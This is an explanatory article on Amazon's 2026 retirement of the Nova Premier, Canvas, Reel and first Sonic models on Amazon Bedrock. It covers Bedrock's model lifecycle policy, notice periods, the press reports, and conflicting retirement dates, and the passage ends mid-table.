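# Amazon's 2026 retirement of Nova models and its effects on Bedrock customers

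## Amazon Bedrock and the Nova models before 2026

In September 2026 Amazon retired four of its own AI models, which customers used through its cloud service for AI models, Amazon Bedrock. Nova Premier took in text, images and video and answered in text. Nova Canvas made images, Nova Reel made short videos, and the first Nova Sonic, which already had a successor, handled spoken conversation. Access to Premier and Sonic ended in the middle of the month, and access to Canvas and Reel ended on September 30. Amazon did not move customers to other models automatically, so they had to update any software that still called one of the four before access ended, or its requests would fail.

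Bedrock is part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. A company can, for example, send its contracts to an AI model on Bedrock and get summaries back without owning the hardware the model needs. Most of the models come from other companies. Late in 2026, AWS's *Models at a glance* listed 18 outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, alongside Amazon's own Nova models and older Titan models.

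### How an application calls a model

An application sends requests to Bedrock through a network address called an endpoint. Each endpoint serves one Region, AWS's word for a geographic group of data centres, such as us-east-1 (Northern Virginia) or eu-west-1 (Ireland). AWS does not offer every model in every Region. The AWS document *Nova Canvas* lists three Regions for the image model (Northern Virginia, Ireland and Tokyo), so a customer whose other systems ran in Frankfurt had to send its image requests abroad.

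The application must also name a model in the `modelId` field of every request. According to AWS's developer reference, this field usually holds a model ID, the fixed name of one version of one model. Premier's was `amazon.nova-premier-v1:0`, which gives the company, model and version in that order. Reel had two IDs, ending in `v1:0` and `v1:1`, because AWS released a second version and kept the first running under its old ID.

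According to AWS's *Nova Premier*, customers could use Premier only through cross-Region inference, in which an application calls an endpoint in one Region and AWS may process the request in another. For Premier, the Regions were Northern Virginia, Ohio and Oregon. This route has a separate ID, which adds `us.` to the front of the ordinary one, so a developer searching old code for Premier might have had to look for both.

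The rest of the request depends on the model. An application sent Premier a list of messages and a limit on the length of the answer. For Canvas, it specified the task (making an image from text, for example), a description such as "A photograph of a cup of coffee", and the number of images and their height and width. The response contained the finished image. Video takes longer to produce, so an application using Reel started a job, named a location in S3 (AWS's file storage service), and collected the video from there once the job had finished.

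A model's request format affects how easily customers can replace it when it is retired. Premier accepted Bedrock's common request format for conversational models, the Converse API (an application programming interface, or API, is a set of commands that one program uses to call another). An application written for Converse can often switch from one text model to another by changing little more than the model ID, although the new model may well answer differently. Canvas and Reel did not accept Converse, so their customers wrote requests in a format specific to each model.

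### Why a retired model breaks an application

AWS does not put a newer model behind an old ID. This suits customers while the model is available, because they have usually tested their prompts against a particular version and do not want it to change suddenly. Once AWS removes that version, however, Bedrock returns an error when an application uses its ID. For Reel, according to AWS's *Nova Reel*, the error is a `ResourceNotFoundException` with the explanation "This model version has reached the end of its life".

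An application can stop working after a model's end date even if its own code has not changed. A shop's website that used Canvas to draw product backgrounds, for example, could have run untouched for a year and then failed on the first request after that date. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the policy that covers these models, states that "Migration will not happen automatically" and that customers must update their application's code before the end date.

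AWS also advertises that Bedrock customers can swap models "without rewriting code". This is a fair claim for two text models that share a request format, at least if the developers kept the model ID in a settings file. Even then, somebody has to choose the new model, check its answers and deploy the change. For an application built around Canvas or Reel, the claim greatly understates the work involved.

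### What customers pay

Bedrock normally charges by use, and the unit depends on what the model produces. For text models the unit is the token, a short word or part of a word, and customers pay a higher rate for the tokens the model writes than for those they send. An independent price listing, also titled *Nova Premier* and last checked on 8 September 2026, gives Premier's rates as $2.50 per million input tokens and $12.50 per million output tokens. At those rates, a customer who sent a 100,000-token report and got back a 1,000-token summary paid about 26 cents, nearly all of it for the input.

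DeepLearning.AI's article on the launch, *Competitive Performance, Competitive Prices*, lists Canvas at 4 cents for an image of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and 8 cents for one of up to 2,048 by 2,048, and Reel at 8 cents per second of video. Reel's longest clip at launch was six seconds, which cost 48 cents.

Some customers with heavy or steady traffic reserve capacity in advance, which AWS calls Provisioned Throughput. Others fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. AWS's *What is Amazon Nova?* shows both options for three of the first Nova text models, Pro, Lite and Micro, but neither for Premier. Premier's customers therefore had no reserved capacity or fine-tuned copies of the model to give up.

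### The Nova family at the end of 2025

Amazon announced the first Nova models in December 2024. It pitched them largely on price: Fortune (2024) reported the company's claim that they were at least 75 percent cheaper than comparable models on AWS. Five of them were available at once. Premier was to follow in the first quarter of 2025, according to Amazon at the time, and in fact came out on 30 April, the date of AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025). (The model's documentation page on Bedrock gives 31 October 2025 as the launch date. That looks like a mistake, since AWS had announced general availability six months earlier, and the catalogue in AWS's *Additional resources* also has the April date.)

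Nova Premier was the top model in the first generation. Its context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once, was one million tokens, which AWS equated with documents of more than 400 pages or a 90-minute video. Nova Pro and Nova Lite could take in 300,000 tokens.

AWS also marketed Premier as a teacher model for distillation, which trains a smaller, cheaper model on a large model's outputs. In AWS's example, it used Premier to train Nova Pro to choose software tools and call APIs. The distilled Pro was 20 percent more accurate at those calls than the ordinary Pro and consistently matched Premier, while keeping Pro's speed and lower cost. A customer who had distilled a model this way needed Premier only during training and could keep using the smaller model after AWS retired Premier.

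The second generation, Nova 2, followed on 2 December 2025 at re:Invent, AWS's yearly conference. The table shows the whole family at the end of that month. "Preview" marks a model that only selected customers could use; the others were generally available.

| Model | Launched | Inputs | Outputs | Purpose | Status at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | December 2024 | Text | Text | Fast, cheap text work such as classification and summaries | Available |
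| Nova Lite | December 2024 | Text, images, video | Text | Low-cost work with mixed media | Available |
| Nova Pro | December 2024 | Text, images, video | Text | Harder tasks at moderate cost | Available |
| Nova Canvas | December 2024 | Text, images | Images | Making and editing images | Available |
| Nova Reel | December 2024 | Text, images | Video | Making short videos | Available |
| Nova Premier | April 2025 | Text, images, video | Text | Complex tasks; teacher for distillation | Available |
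| Nova Sonic | April 2025 | Speech | Speech, text | Spoken conversation | Available |
| Nova Multimodal Embeddings | October 2025 | Text, documents, images, video, audio | Lists of numbers that represent the content | Search across different media | Available |
| Nova 2 Lite | December 2025 | Text, images, video | Text | Everyday reasoning tasks | Available |
| Nova 2 Pro | December 2025 | Text, images, video, speech | Text | Complex tasks with many steps | **Preview** |
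| Nova 2 Omni | December 2025 | Text, images, video, speech | Text, images | Reasoning over mixed media; making images | **Preview** |
| Nova 2 Sonic | December 2025 | Speech, text | Speech, text | Spoken conversation | Available |

The main technical novelty in Nova 2 was extended thinking, a setting in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. It uses more tokens and so costs more. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) describes three levels, low, medium and high, that developers can choose from in Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Pro. Both models also had a context window of a million tokens, so the cheaper Nova 2 Lite now offered the length that had been Premier's advantage.

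Press coverage of the launch did not clearly distinguish released models from previews. SiliconANGLE's *AWS expands Nova foundation models, adds multimodal support* (2025) reported that all four new models were "available now". But according to AWS, Nova 2 Pro was in preview, with early access for customers of Nova Forge, a service companies use to build their own versions of Nova models. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Omni in Preview* (2025) set the same condition for Omni. Other customers had to ask their AWS account team for access. Forge cost $100,000 a year, according to CNBC reporting cited by BusinessGhana, so many small customers could not afford to get early access that way.

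This line-up was awkward for users of Premier, Canvas and Reel. The new model closest to Premier was Nova 2 Pro, which AWS called its most intelligent, and the only new model that could make images was Omni. Both were in preview, and no Nova 2 model made video. Omni never got a formal retirement date. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life*, which covered the reported cutbacks in the summer of 2026, distinguished Omni from the models with a published end date.

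### How many customers used Nova

Amazon's public figures are for the Nova family as a whole. In July 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Nova was "the second most popular foundation model in Bedrock", in remarks that TipRanks published. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that customers adapt to their own tasks.) In those remarks, Jassy did not say whether he was measuring popularity by customers, requests or revenue.

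At re:Invent that December, AWS head Matt Garman spoke of "tens of thousands of customers" and named Infosys, Blue Origin and Robinhood among them, BusinessGhana reported. Amazon put the total at more than 50,000 in an overview it published on 31 July 2026 and updated on 22 October.

That count includes everyone who used Nova for any purpose, so it does not measure how many customers the retirements affected. A company that ran a chatbot on Nova Micro, for example, lost nothing when Canvas closed. The overview also does not define a customer, so a developer who tried a model once may count the same as a bank that relied on it every day.

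Amazon appears to have published no usage figures for individual Nova models, including Premier, Canvas and Reel, beyond occasional case studies of single companies. According to AWS, Observe.AI, which analyses calls for contact centres, was sending about 90,000 requests a minute to Bedrock with Nova Lite and processing around 100 million tokens a minute. This shows how heavily one business can depend on a single Nova model. But Lite was not among the models that Amazon retired in September 2026, and one large user's figures don't show how much other customers used Nova.

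## How Bedrock retires a model

AWS classes each Bedrock model as Active, Legacy or End-of-Life (EOL). A Legacy model still works but has a retirement date. After EOL, requests to the model fail. AWS can set the state separately for each Region, so a model may be Active in Sydney and Legacy in Northern Virginia.

The company that made the model, which AWS calls the provider, decides when to move it to Legacy. For the Nova models, that was Amazon itself. The rules that follow depend on when the model launched. All four retired Nova models came out before 7 September 2026, so they fell under the older of AWS's two policies, which gives customers these options in each state:

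| What a customer wants to do | Active | Legacy | After EOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep sending requests | Yes | Yes, but may lose access after 15 days without use | No, except by private arrangement with the provider |
| Start using the model for the first time | Yes | No | No |
| Buy new Provisioned Throughput | Yes, if the model supports it | No | No |
| Start a new fine-tuning job | Yes, if the model supports it | No | No |
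| Run a model fine-tuned earlier | Yes | Yes, with some limits | AWS tells customers to move before this date |
| Raise the account's usage limit | Can apply | Unlikely in the last months | No |

### Active: at least 12 months from launch to EOL

While a model is Active, its provider maintains it and fixes bugs, and customers can use every feature it supports. They can also ask AWS to raise their quota, the limit on how much an account may send to the model.

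AWS promises to keep a model on Bedrock for at least 12 months after launch. The Legacy months count towards those 12, so the Active period can be much shorter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for example, arrived on Bedrock on 22 May 2025, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. It became Legacy on 1 October and had an EOL date of 31 May 2026. That date was 12 months and nine days after launch, but the model was Active for little more than four months. A customer who built an application on it in late September 2025 had about eight months before having to replace it.

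Many models last longer than the minimum. AWS could have retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year after its launch in late September 2025, but the model only became Legacy in October 2026, with an EOL date of 8 April 2027.

### Legacy: at least six months' notice

When a provider moves a model to Legacy, AWS tells customers its end-of-life date, which should be at least six months away. Existing customers can keep using the same model ID until then. The four Nova models that became Legacy in March 2026 all got at least six months' notice.

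Some other models did not get the promised six months. In October 2026 AWS moved several old Claude models to Legacy in Regions where they were still running, and AWS's table lists EOL dates only 31 to 43 days later. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, became Legacy in Mumbai, Seoul and Singapore on 10 October, with an EOL date of 13 November. AWS had already retired it in Northern Virginia and several other Regions that September, and may have considered that enough warning, but the policy makes no exception for models already retired elsewhere. A customer in Mumbai who had relied on the six-month promise had less than five weeks to move.

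A model can also become more expensive to use late in its Legacy period. If its EOL date falls after 1 February 2026, its provider can start what AWS calls public extended access once the model has been Legacy for at least three months. This phase lasts at least another three months, and the provider may charge more during it. AWS gives the phase's starting date and any planned price rise in the first Legacy notice, and warns customers again before any further increase.

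Barking Iguana's *Surviving a Model Deprecation on Bedrock*, a guide for developers, gives the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose extended-access price from 1 December 2025 was $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, double the ordinary $3 and $15. A company that spent $5,000 a month on the model would have paid $10,000 for the same work.

Customers with a private pricing agreement or Provisioned Throughput keep their existing terms and don't pay the higher price, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock model lifecycle*, a Hong Kong training centre's copy of an AWS blog post. The post also says that AWS does not expect to approve quota increases during extended access, so a customer whose traffic is growing needs to ask for a higher limit before that phase begins.

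Amazon seems not to have used extended access for the retired Nova models. In May 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* listed an extended access start date for most of the Legacy models from other companies, but none for Nova Premier, Canvas, Reel or Sonic.

### Losing access before the EOL date

Existing customers can count on a Legacy model through its EOL date only if they keep using it, because AWS may withdraw it after 15 days without use. Software that runs once a month or once a quarter could therefore lose access early, though a chatbot that answers questions all day is unlikely to be affected.

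AWS may not always apply the 15-day limit, but it is the safe assumption. In May 2026, while the Nova models were in Legacy, AWS warned on its policy page that customers might lose access "due to inactivity" but gave no number of days. On AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, a customer who had lost access to Claude 3.5 Haiku quoted an error message with a 30-day limit.

That customer's question, AWS re:Post's *Claude 3.5 Haiku marked as Legacy in us-west-2*, also shows that regaining access can be difficult. The customer tried the ordinary model ID, the cross-Region ID and the chat page in the Bedrock console, and none worked. AWS Support suggested two commands for renewing the account's agreement to use the model, but the customer's version of the AWS command-line tool did not include them. The accepted answer repeated the commands and advised updating the tool. The customer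 did not report whether this worked.

Suppose an insurer used Nova Premier once a quarter to summarise its claims files in a batch job, in which Bedrock processes a large set of requests together. The job ran normally on 31 December 2025. Premier became Legacy on 13 March 2026, with an EOL date of 14 September. Going by those dates alone, the insurer could expect to run the job twice more, on 31 March and 30 June, before it needed a new model.

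But by 31 March the insurer had not called Premier for 90 days, and the model had been in Legacy status for 18 days. AWS could have refused to run the job that day, five and a half months before the EOL date.

AWS might have allowed the March job. The insurer would then have made no calls for another 91 days, so the June job could have failed under either a 15-day or a 30-day limit, 11 weeks before EOL. The September job, due on the 30th, would have come after EOL.

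The insurer could have avoided this by sending Premier a very short request every week. A request with ten input tokens and five output tokens costs less than a hundredth of a cent at Premier's prices. The AWS blog post describes the rule in terms of inactive accounts, so the weekly request should come from the same AWS account as the real job. Tests run from a separate account may not keep the model available to a company's live application.

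Barking Iguana recommends the same precaution to companies that have already switched. They often want to keep the old model as a fallback for a few weeks in case the new one performs badly. If they send all their traffic to the new model, they may lose access to the old one after 15 days.

### Fine-tuned models and reserved capacity

Fine-tuned models are harder to replace because each one depends on the base model it was trained from. A customer can't transfer the fine-tuning to a newer base model by changing an ID, and has to repeat the training and test the results again.

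Once the base model is Legacy, customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs on it or buy new Provisioned Throughput for it. Existing deployments keep working, whether they run on reserved capacity or on demand, with per-token billing. Customers can also create new on-demand deployments during the Legacy period from models they fine-tuned before it began.

Many customers can't use that last option. AWS introduced on-demand deployment for customised models on 16 July 2025. According to Barking Iguana, it works only in Northern Virginia and Oregon, for a short list of base models, and for models customised on or after that date. A company that fine-tuned a model in May 2025 would therefore need Provisioned Throughput to run it. If the company cancelled that capacity after the base model became Legacy, it could not buy more and would have no way to run its fine-tuned model on Bedrock.

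AWS charges for Provisioned Throughput by the hour, whether or not the customer sends any requests. It gives a discount to customers who commit to one or six months, but they cannot end the commitment early. A company that committed to six months just before a Legacy notice could be paying for the old model almost until its EOL date. It would also have to pay for the replacement while it compared the two models and moved its traffic.

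A few customers avoid the problem by training a model elsewhere and importing it into Bedrock, since such a model has no base version there for AWS to retire. The rules on reserved capacity mattered for one of the retired Nova models, Canvas, which had offered Provisioned Throughput since April 2025.

### How customers find out

AWS announces a Legacy period by email, in the Bedrock console and on the AWS Health Dashboard, which shows events affecting a customer's account. According to the blog post that HKU SPACE AI Hub copied, the emails go by default to the account's root user (the login that owns the account) and its operations, security and billing contacts.

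The developers who chose the model may not receive the retirement notices. Many companies opened their AWS account years ago with an email address that few employees now check. Customers can add recipients, including email lists and Slack channels, through the AWS User Notifications console. They should also check that their email filters don't block messages from health@aws.com.

A more dependable method is to have a script check the model's status every day. The following command asks for all of Amazon's models in Northern Virginia:

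`aws bedrock list-foundation-models --by-provider Amazon --region us-east-1`

The command calls an API operation named ListFoundationModels. A related operation, GetFoundationModel, returns the details of a single model. In both cases the response includes a field called `modelLifecycle`, which can contain five pieces of information, according to AWS's *FoundationModelLifecycle*:

- `status`: either `ACTIVE` or `LEGACY`
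- `startOfLifeTime`: when the model launched
- `legacyTime`: when it enters Legacy
- `publicExtendedAccessTime`: when the provider may start charging more
- `endOfLifeTime`: when the model stops being available

Only the `status` field is always present. *I Tried Out OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, Now Generally Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), an article from the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, reproduces the response for a model that had launched the day before. The response contained the status `ACTIVE` and the launch time, but no other dates. A script must therefore handle missing fields.

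The API also has no EOL status, so a script that waits for one will never send a warning. The script should send a warning as soon as the status becomes `LEGACY`, then use `endOfLifeTime` to count the remaining days. It also needs to check every Region the application uses, since a model can be Legacy in one and Active in another. AWS warns that a model won't necessarily stay available indefinitely in a Region that isn't listed in its retirement table.

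For the same reason, only AWS's retirement dates matter to customers planning a move on Bedrock. Anthropic or Cohere may withdraw a model from their own services on a different day, but the dates on their websites don't apply to the Bedrock version.

### At EOL

AWS removes a model "on, or soon after" its EOL date. Applications that nobody has updated by then get the `ResourceNotFoundException` error.

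A model can keep responding for months after its end-of-life (EOL) date. *JAWS UG AI/ML #32 Amazon BedrockモデルのライフサイクルとEOL対応/How Amazon Bedrock Model Lifecycle Works* (quiver, 2025), a talk for a Japanese group of AWS users, describes a test on 29 October 2025 that sent "Hello!" to two retired Claude models in Northern Virginia. Claude 2.1 returned the expected error, but Claude 3 Sonnet replied as usual, more than three months after its EOL date of 21 July.

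AWS later gave Claude 3 Sonnet a second retirement schedule in the same Region. In May 2026, the table on AWS's policy page listed the model as entering Legacy in January 2026 and reaching EOL on 30 July, just over a year after the original date. Customers who had missed the first deadline got extra time they could not have planned on. A successful request on the day after EOL therefore does not prove that an application is safe, because the old ID may still be in the code and the application may stop working weeks later.

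When a Legacy or retired model stops responding, the error message usually shows why. In the re:Post case, the message began "Access denied" and said that the account had not been using the model. That customer had some chance of regaining access. A message that the version "has reached the end of its life" means that AWS has removed the model and the customer needs another one.

The one exception is that AWS allows a customer and a provider to arrange access privately after EOL. The policy gives no prices or conditions, and presumably a provider would agree only if the customer's business was worth the cost of keeping the model running. For the Nova models, customers would have had to negotiate with Amazon.

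### The policy for models launched from 7 September 2026

For newer models, AWS has replaced the general guarantees with terms for each model, which it lists on the model's page in the Bedrock documentation (the "model card"). According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, the card shows, where applicable, a date before which the model will not reach EOL and the length of its Legacy period. The Legacy period is six months for most models and 45 days for the rest. AWS adds the actual EOL date to the card when the Legacy period begins.

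| | Launched before 7 September 2026 | Launched on or after 7 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time on Bedrock | 12 months for every model | Depends on the date on the model's card |
| Notice before EOL | At least 6 months | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others |
| Higher price during the notice period | Possible after 3 months | AWS describes no such phase |
| New customers during Legacy | No | No |
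| Access after 15 days without use | May end | May end |
| New fine-tuning or Provisioned Throughput during Legacy | No | No |

The new policy makes little difference for some models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launched on Bedrock on 8 September 2026, one day after the policy took effect. AWS's model card, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 8 September 2027 as the earliest EOL date and at least six months as the Legacy period. *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the card for a model that launched in July 2026 under the older policy, gives customers the same one-year and six-month minimums.

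Customers of GPT-6.1 Sol have less protection. OpenAI's own retirement terms, which include exceptions for safety and compliance, apply to that model, and AWS sets no minimum period for it on Bedrock. Companies therefore can't assume that every model will be available for a year, as they reasonably could under the older policy.

The new policy does have advantages. A customer can compare the notice periods of two models before choosing one, and may prefer a slightly weaker model with six months' notice to a stronger one with 45 days. There is also no mention of public extended access. Under the older rules a customer could be sure of the ordinary price for only the first three months of Legacy, whereas the new policy describes no point at which the price goes up. (AWS doesn't promise to keep prices fixed, however.)

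Overall, the older policy protected customers better because it gave every model the same minimums, even if AWS did not always keep to them. The new policy's main weakness is its 45-day notice period, which is about a quarter of the old one. In that time, a customer has to choose a replacement, test it, adjust the prompts and release the new version, and a large company's security review alone could take longer than 45 days.

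A 45-day Legacy period is also short enough for an occasional job to miss. If the insurer's next model entered such a period on 10 April, it would reach EOL on 25 May. The job would succeed on 31 March and fail on 30 June, without running in between. Unless its staff had read the notice or checked the model's status, the insurer would learn that the model was gone only when the job failed.

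## The retirement dates and the July 2026 report

All four Nova retirements fell under the older policy, so Amazon had to give customers at least six months' notice. It gave that notice in March 2026, in two batches about two weeks apart. By 28 July, when Business Insider reported that Amazon was winding down most of its Nova models, well over half of each notice period had passed.

### The dates

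| Model | Model ID | Regions | Legacy date | EOL date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | `amazon.nova-premier-v1:0` | Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon | 13 March 2026 | 14 September 2026 |
| Nova Sonic (first generation) | `amazon.nova-sonic-v1:0` | Northern Virginia, Stockholm, Tokyo | 13 March 2026 | 14 September 2026 |
| Nova Canvas | `amazon.nova-canvas-v1:0` | Northern Virginia, Ireland, Tokyo | 30 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
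| Nova Reel (first version) | `amazon.nova-reel-v1:0` | Northern Virginia, Ireland, Tokyo | 30 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| Nova Reel (second version) | `amazon.nova-reel-v1:1` | Northern Virginia | 30 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 |

All five rows were in the table on AWS's lifecycle page in May 2026. Canvas and Reel customers got six months. Premier and Sonic customers got one day more, perhaps because 13 September was a Sunday.

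AWS retired Premier, Canvas and Reel in every Region that offered them, so customers could not gain time by sending requests to another Region, as some Claude 3 Haiku users could. Upgrading from Reel's first version to its second didn't help either, because both had the same end-of-life date.

None of the five had a date for public extended access, the phase in which a provider may charge more. Under AWS's policy, every model with an EOL date after 1 February 2026 appears to go through this phase, but the Nova rows have only a dash in the column for it. AWS writes "To be announced" there for DeepSeek-R1 and some other models, so the dash probably means that Amazon planned no such phase and that customers could expect to pay the ordinary price until EOL. The independent price listing for Premier supports this, as it still gave the usual rates on 8 September, six days before the model's EOL.

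Amazon may not charge extra for late use of its own models. Titan Image Generator G1 v2, an older Amazon model with an EOL date of 30 June 2026, had no extended access date either. This was good for customers' budgets, but it also meant that a company using Premier would have seen nothing unusual on its bill before the model stopped working. A company using Claude Sonnet 4 could have seen its costs rise from 14 July, three months before that model's EOL date, and its finance department might have asked why.

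### What Business Insider reported

Business Insider based its article on people familiar with the matter. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*, which draws on Reuters's coverage, gives the main claim that Amazon had begun phasing out most of its flagship Nova models, including Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas. The first Sonic was not among the models named, though AWS had given it the same EOL date as Premier.

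Some employees told Business Insider that the models were in "KTLO" mode, short for "keep the lights on". PYMNTS's *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs* defines KTLO as an engineering term for software that still supports existing customers but is not a main development priority. Engineers keep such a product running and fix serious faults, but are unlikely to release a better version.

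By July, Premier, Canvas and Reel were in maintenance mode and also had Legacy status, a formal designation on Bedrock. Maintenance mode is a decision about Amazon's own staff and computing power. It has no end date, and a model can stay in it for years without becoming Legacy. Only the Legacy notice gave the date when customers' applications would stop working.

Much of the press coverage blurred this difference. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* said the models "stay online" for existing customers, and The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* said they "stay supported". Neither article mentioned the September dates. A Premier customer who read only one of them could reasonably have concluded there was no hurry, even though the model had less than seven weeks left. On 30 July, eWeek gave the dates and explained that the formal notices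 were separate from Amazon's internal decisions about development.

Those notices were not new. On 28 July Premier had been Legacy for four and a half months, and Canvas and Reel for almost four. A customer who first heard of the retirements that day had this much time left:

| Model | Full notice period | Already gone by 28 July | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier, Nova Sonic | 185 days | 137 days | 48 |
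| Nova Canvas, Nova Reel | 184 days | 120 days | 64 |

A Premier customer in this position had 48 days left, about a quarter of the notice period and only three days more than the shortest notice under AWS's newer policy. Most of those days fell in August, when many staff are on holiday. Access could also end sooner because of the 15-day limit on inactivity, so a company that had last called Premier at the beginning of July might already have lost access by the time it read the news.

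### The reported reasons and Amazon's reply

According to Business Insider's sources, Amazon was moving resources from the Nova models to a new frontier model, meaning one that could compete with the best available. Pieter Abbeel, a researcher who joined Amazon from the robotics company Covariant, led this work. According to PYMNTS's summary, Business Insider took the change to mean that Amazon wanted to concentrate its researchers and computing power on its largest priorities instead of continuing to invest in text, image and video models.

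Changes in management fit this explanation. The Next Web reported that Amazon's previous AI chief, Rohit Prasad, had spread its efforts over many kinds of model. Peter DeSantis, who took over the combined AI group in December 2025, put scarce computing power into fewer projects. The week before Business Insider's article, Amazon had also cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence (AGI) organisation, the division that built its models. eWeek reported that some of the cuts were in model customisation, data services and post-training (improving a model's behaviour after its main training), which would leave fewer people to improve the models Amazon already sells.

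The Next Web added two commercial reasons, that the models were expensive to run for the value they returned and that cheaper rivals were putting pressure on them, but gave no figures for either. The first reason is compatible with Amazon's marketing of the Nova family on its low prices, since a model can be cheap for customers and still expensive for its owner to run. It could also be consistent with Andy Jassy's statement in 2025 that Nova was the second most popular model family on Bedrock. He was speaking of the whole family, and its cheaper text models could have accounted for most of that use.

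In the replies that other outlets published, Amazon did not deny that it had stopped developing the four models. It told Reuters that it was "continuing to invest in and support the Nova models our customers rely on today". According to The Next Web, a spokesperson also rejected the idea of a retreat and said that AI models remained among the most important things Amazon was working on.

Amazon gave its fullest reply to PYMNTS, saying that it adjusts its range of models to what customers need, generally supports models in production "for extended periods", and always provides "clear guidance and migration paths".

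The reply was too general to help most of the affected customers. Some companies still relied on Premier, Canvas or Reel that day, and Amazon had already set dates for removing all three. Its promise to support the models that customers "rely on today" presumably referred to other Nova models. The March notices gave clear guidance about timing, but Amazon had no newer video model for Reel's customers to migrate to.

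Nobody at Amazon appears to have said publicly that the reorganisation caused the March retirements, but the timing makes it plausible, since DeSantis took over in December and the first notices followed about three months later. The retirements could also be routine. AWS says in its policy that, in most cases, "model providers sunset a model after newer versions become available". That explanation fits the first Sonic well, because Nova 2 Sonic had replaced it in December 2025. It fits Premier less well, because Nova 2 Pro was still in preview at the end of 2025, and it does not fit Reel at all. A decision to spend less on images and video explains the loss of Canvas and Reel better than routine replacement does.

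### Nova 2 Omni

For Bedrock customers, the main news in Business Insider's article was about Nova 2 Omni, the only one of the four named models without a retirement notice. Amazon had never released Omni beyond preview. eWeek noted in July that it had no published end-of-life date, so its reported move to maintenance mode was not a confirmed shutdown.

Customers in the preview could use Omni to test whether one model could replace separate tools for analysing and making images. But they could not count on a general release, or on the preview lasting until any particular date.

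It is also unclear whether Bedrock's usual guarantees covered customers using the Omni preview. The 12-month minimum starts when a model "launches", and the policy does not mention previews. If the preview on 2 December 2025 counted as a launch, the minimum ended on 2 December 2026, though Amazon would still owe users six months' notice. If it did not count, nothing in the policy would prevent Amazon from closing the preview much sooner. A careful customer would have assumed that the preview did not count and kept Omni out of any product that had to work every day.

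This mattered most to Canvas customers, because Omni was the only newer Nova model that made images and so the obvious Amazon model to try next. But a company that moved to Omni would have switched from a model with a known end date to one that Amazon had reportedly stopped developing and might be able to withdraw at short notice.

Since July, Amazon appears to have announced neither a general release of Omni nor an end date. In November, AWS's lifecycle page did not list Omni among the models with a scheduled EOL date or among those already retired. The page had also left Omni out in May, so its absence does not show whether the preview is still open. Amazon could also end a preview by writing to the customers in it, without public notice. Customers who still use Omni can ask their AWS account team how long it will stay available.

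### Did access to Nova Premier end?

In November, AWS listed the other retired Nova models (Canvas, both versions of Reel and the first Sonic) among those past their EOL dates, to which requests fail. Reel's documentation page also has a notice that the model "is no longer available". AWS has not confirmed Premier's end in this way, and its records on that model conflict.

The first conflict is between dates on Premier's model card, its page in the Bedrock documentation. AWS gives three there:

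- a launch date of 31 October 2025
- an "EOL no sooner than" date of 31 October 2026
- an EOL date of 14 September 2026

The last two dates cannot both be right, since the EOL date is 47 days before the stated earliest possible EOL date. The independent price listing already showed both dates on 8 September, before the retirement. A customer who saw only the October date might have planned to finish moving in mid-October, about a month after the model's EOL date.

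A wrong launch date on the card would explain the contradiction. The "no sooner than" date is exactly one year after the launch date listed there, so AWS probably calculated it by adding the 12-month minimum. But AWS had announced Premier's general availability on 30 April 2025, so the minimum ended on 30 April 2026, more than four months before the September EOL date. If Premier had launched on 31 October 2025, Amazon would have broken its own policy by retiring it after ten and a half months.

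The "no sooner than" line may be a recent addition. It belongs to the policy for models launched from 7 September 2026, under which AWS puts each model's terms on its card. AWS may have added the line to older cards at about the same time, using whatever launch date it had on file. The 14 September date is more reliable because it appears both on the card and in the lifecycle table.

The second conflict concerns what happened after that date. In November, neither table on AWS's lifecycle page listed Premier, and its model card still gave its status as Legacy. Taken literally, those records would mean that Premier had no past or upcoming end date.

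The missing row is weak evidence that Premier was not retired, because AWS's list of retired models is incomplete. It also omits Titan Image Generator G1 v2, Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which all had EOL dates in May or June 2026. Limiting the list to recent retirements wouldn't explain all the omissions, because it includes Llama models with an EOL date of 7 July but not several Claude models that were due to be retired in some Regions on 30 July. The May version of the page had the opposite fault, as it still showed Titan Text Large, whose EOL date was in October 2025, although AWS said the table excluded models past their EOL dates.

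The status on the card is not much stronger evidence. The card says the older policy covers models launched before 7 September 2026, so AWS must have edited the card around the time it introduced the new policy, but it may not have done so again after the 14th. Even the page for Reel, which has a clear notice at the top, still shows "Legacy" beside each Region further down.

AWS does not appear to have postponed Premier's retirement. When it postponed Claude 3 Sonnet's by about a year, it published the new EOL date in its table of scheduled retirements, and Premier has no row there. The first Sonic, which had the same Legacy and EOL dates as Premier, is on the retired list.

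Access to Premier therefore probably ended on 14 September or soon afterwards, though AWS has not said so as plainly as it did for Reel. A few requests may have succeeded after that date, as they did for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2025. A company that finds `amazon.nova-premier-v1:0` in its code can send one short request to check whether the model still responds, but it should replace the model either way.

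### Did Amazon retire the Nova models unusually early?

The Nova models lasted about as long on Bedrock as many models from other companies. The table lists them by how long each was on the service, from launch to EOL.

| Model | Launch | Legacy date | EOL date | Time on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 1 October 2025 | 31 May 2026 | 12 months |
| **Nova Premier** | 30 April 2025 | 13 March 2026 | 14 September 2026 | 16½ months |
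| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | About 17 months |
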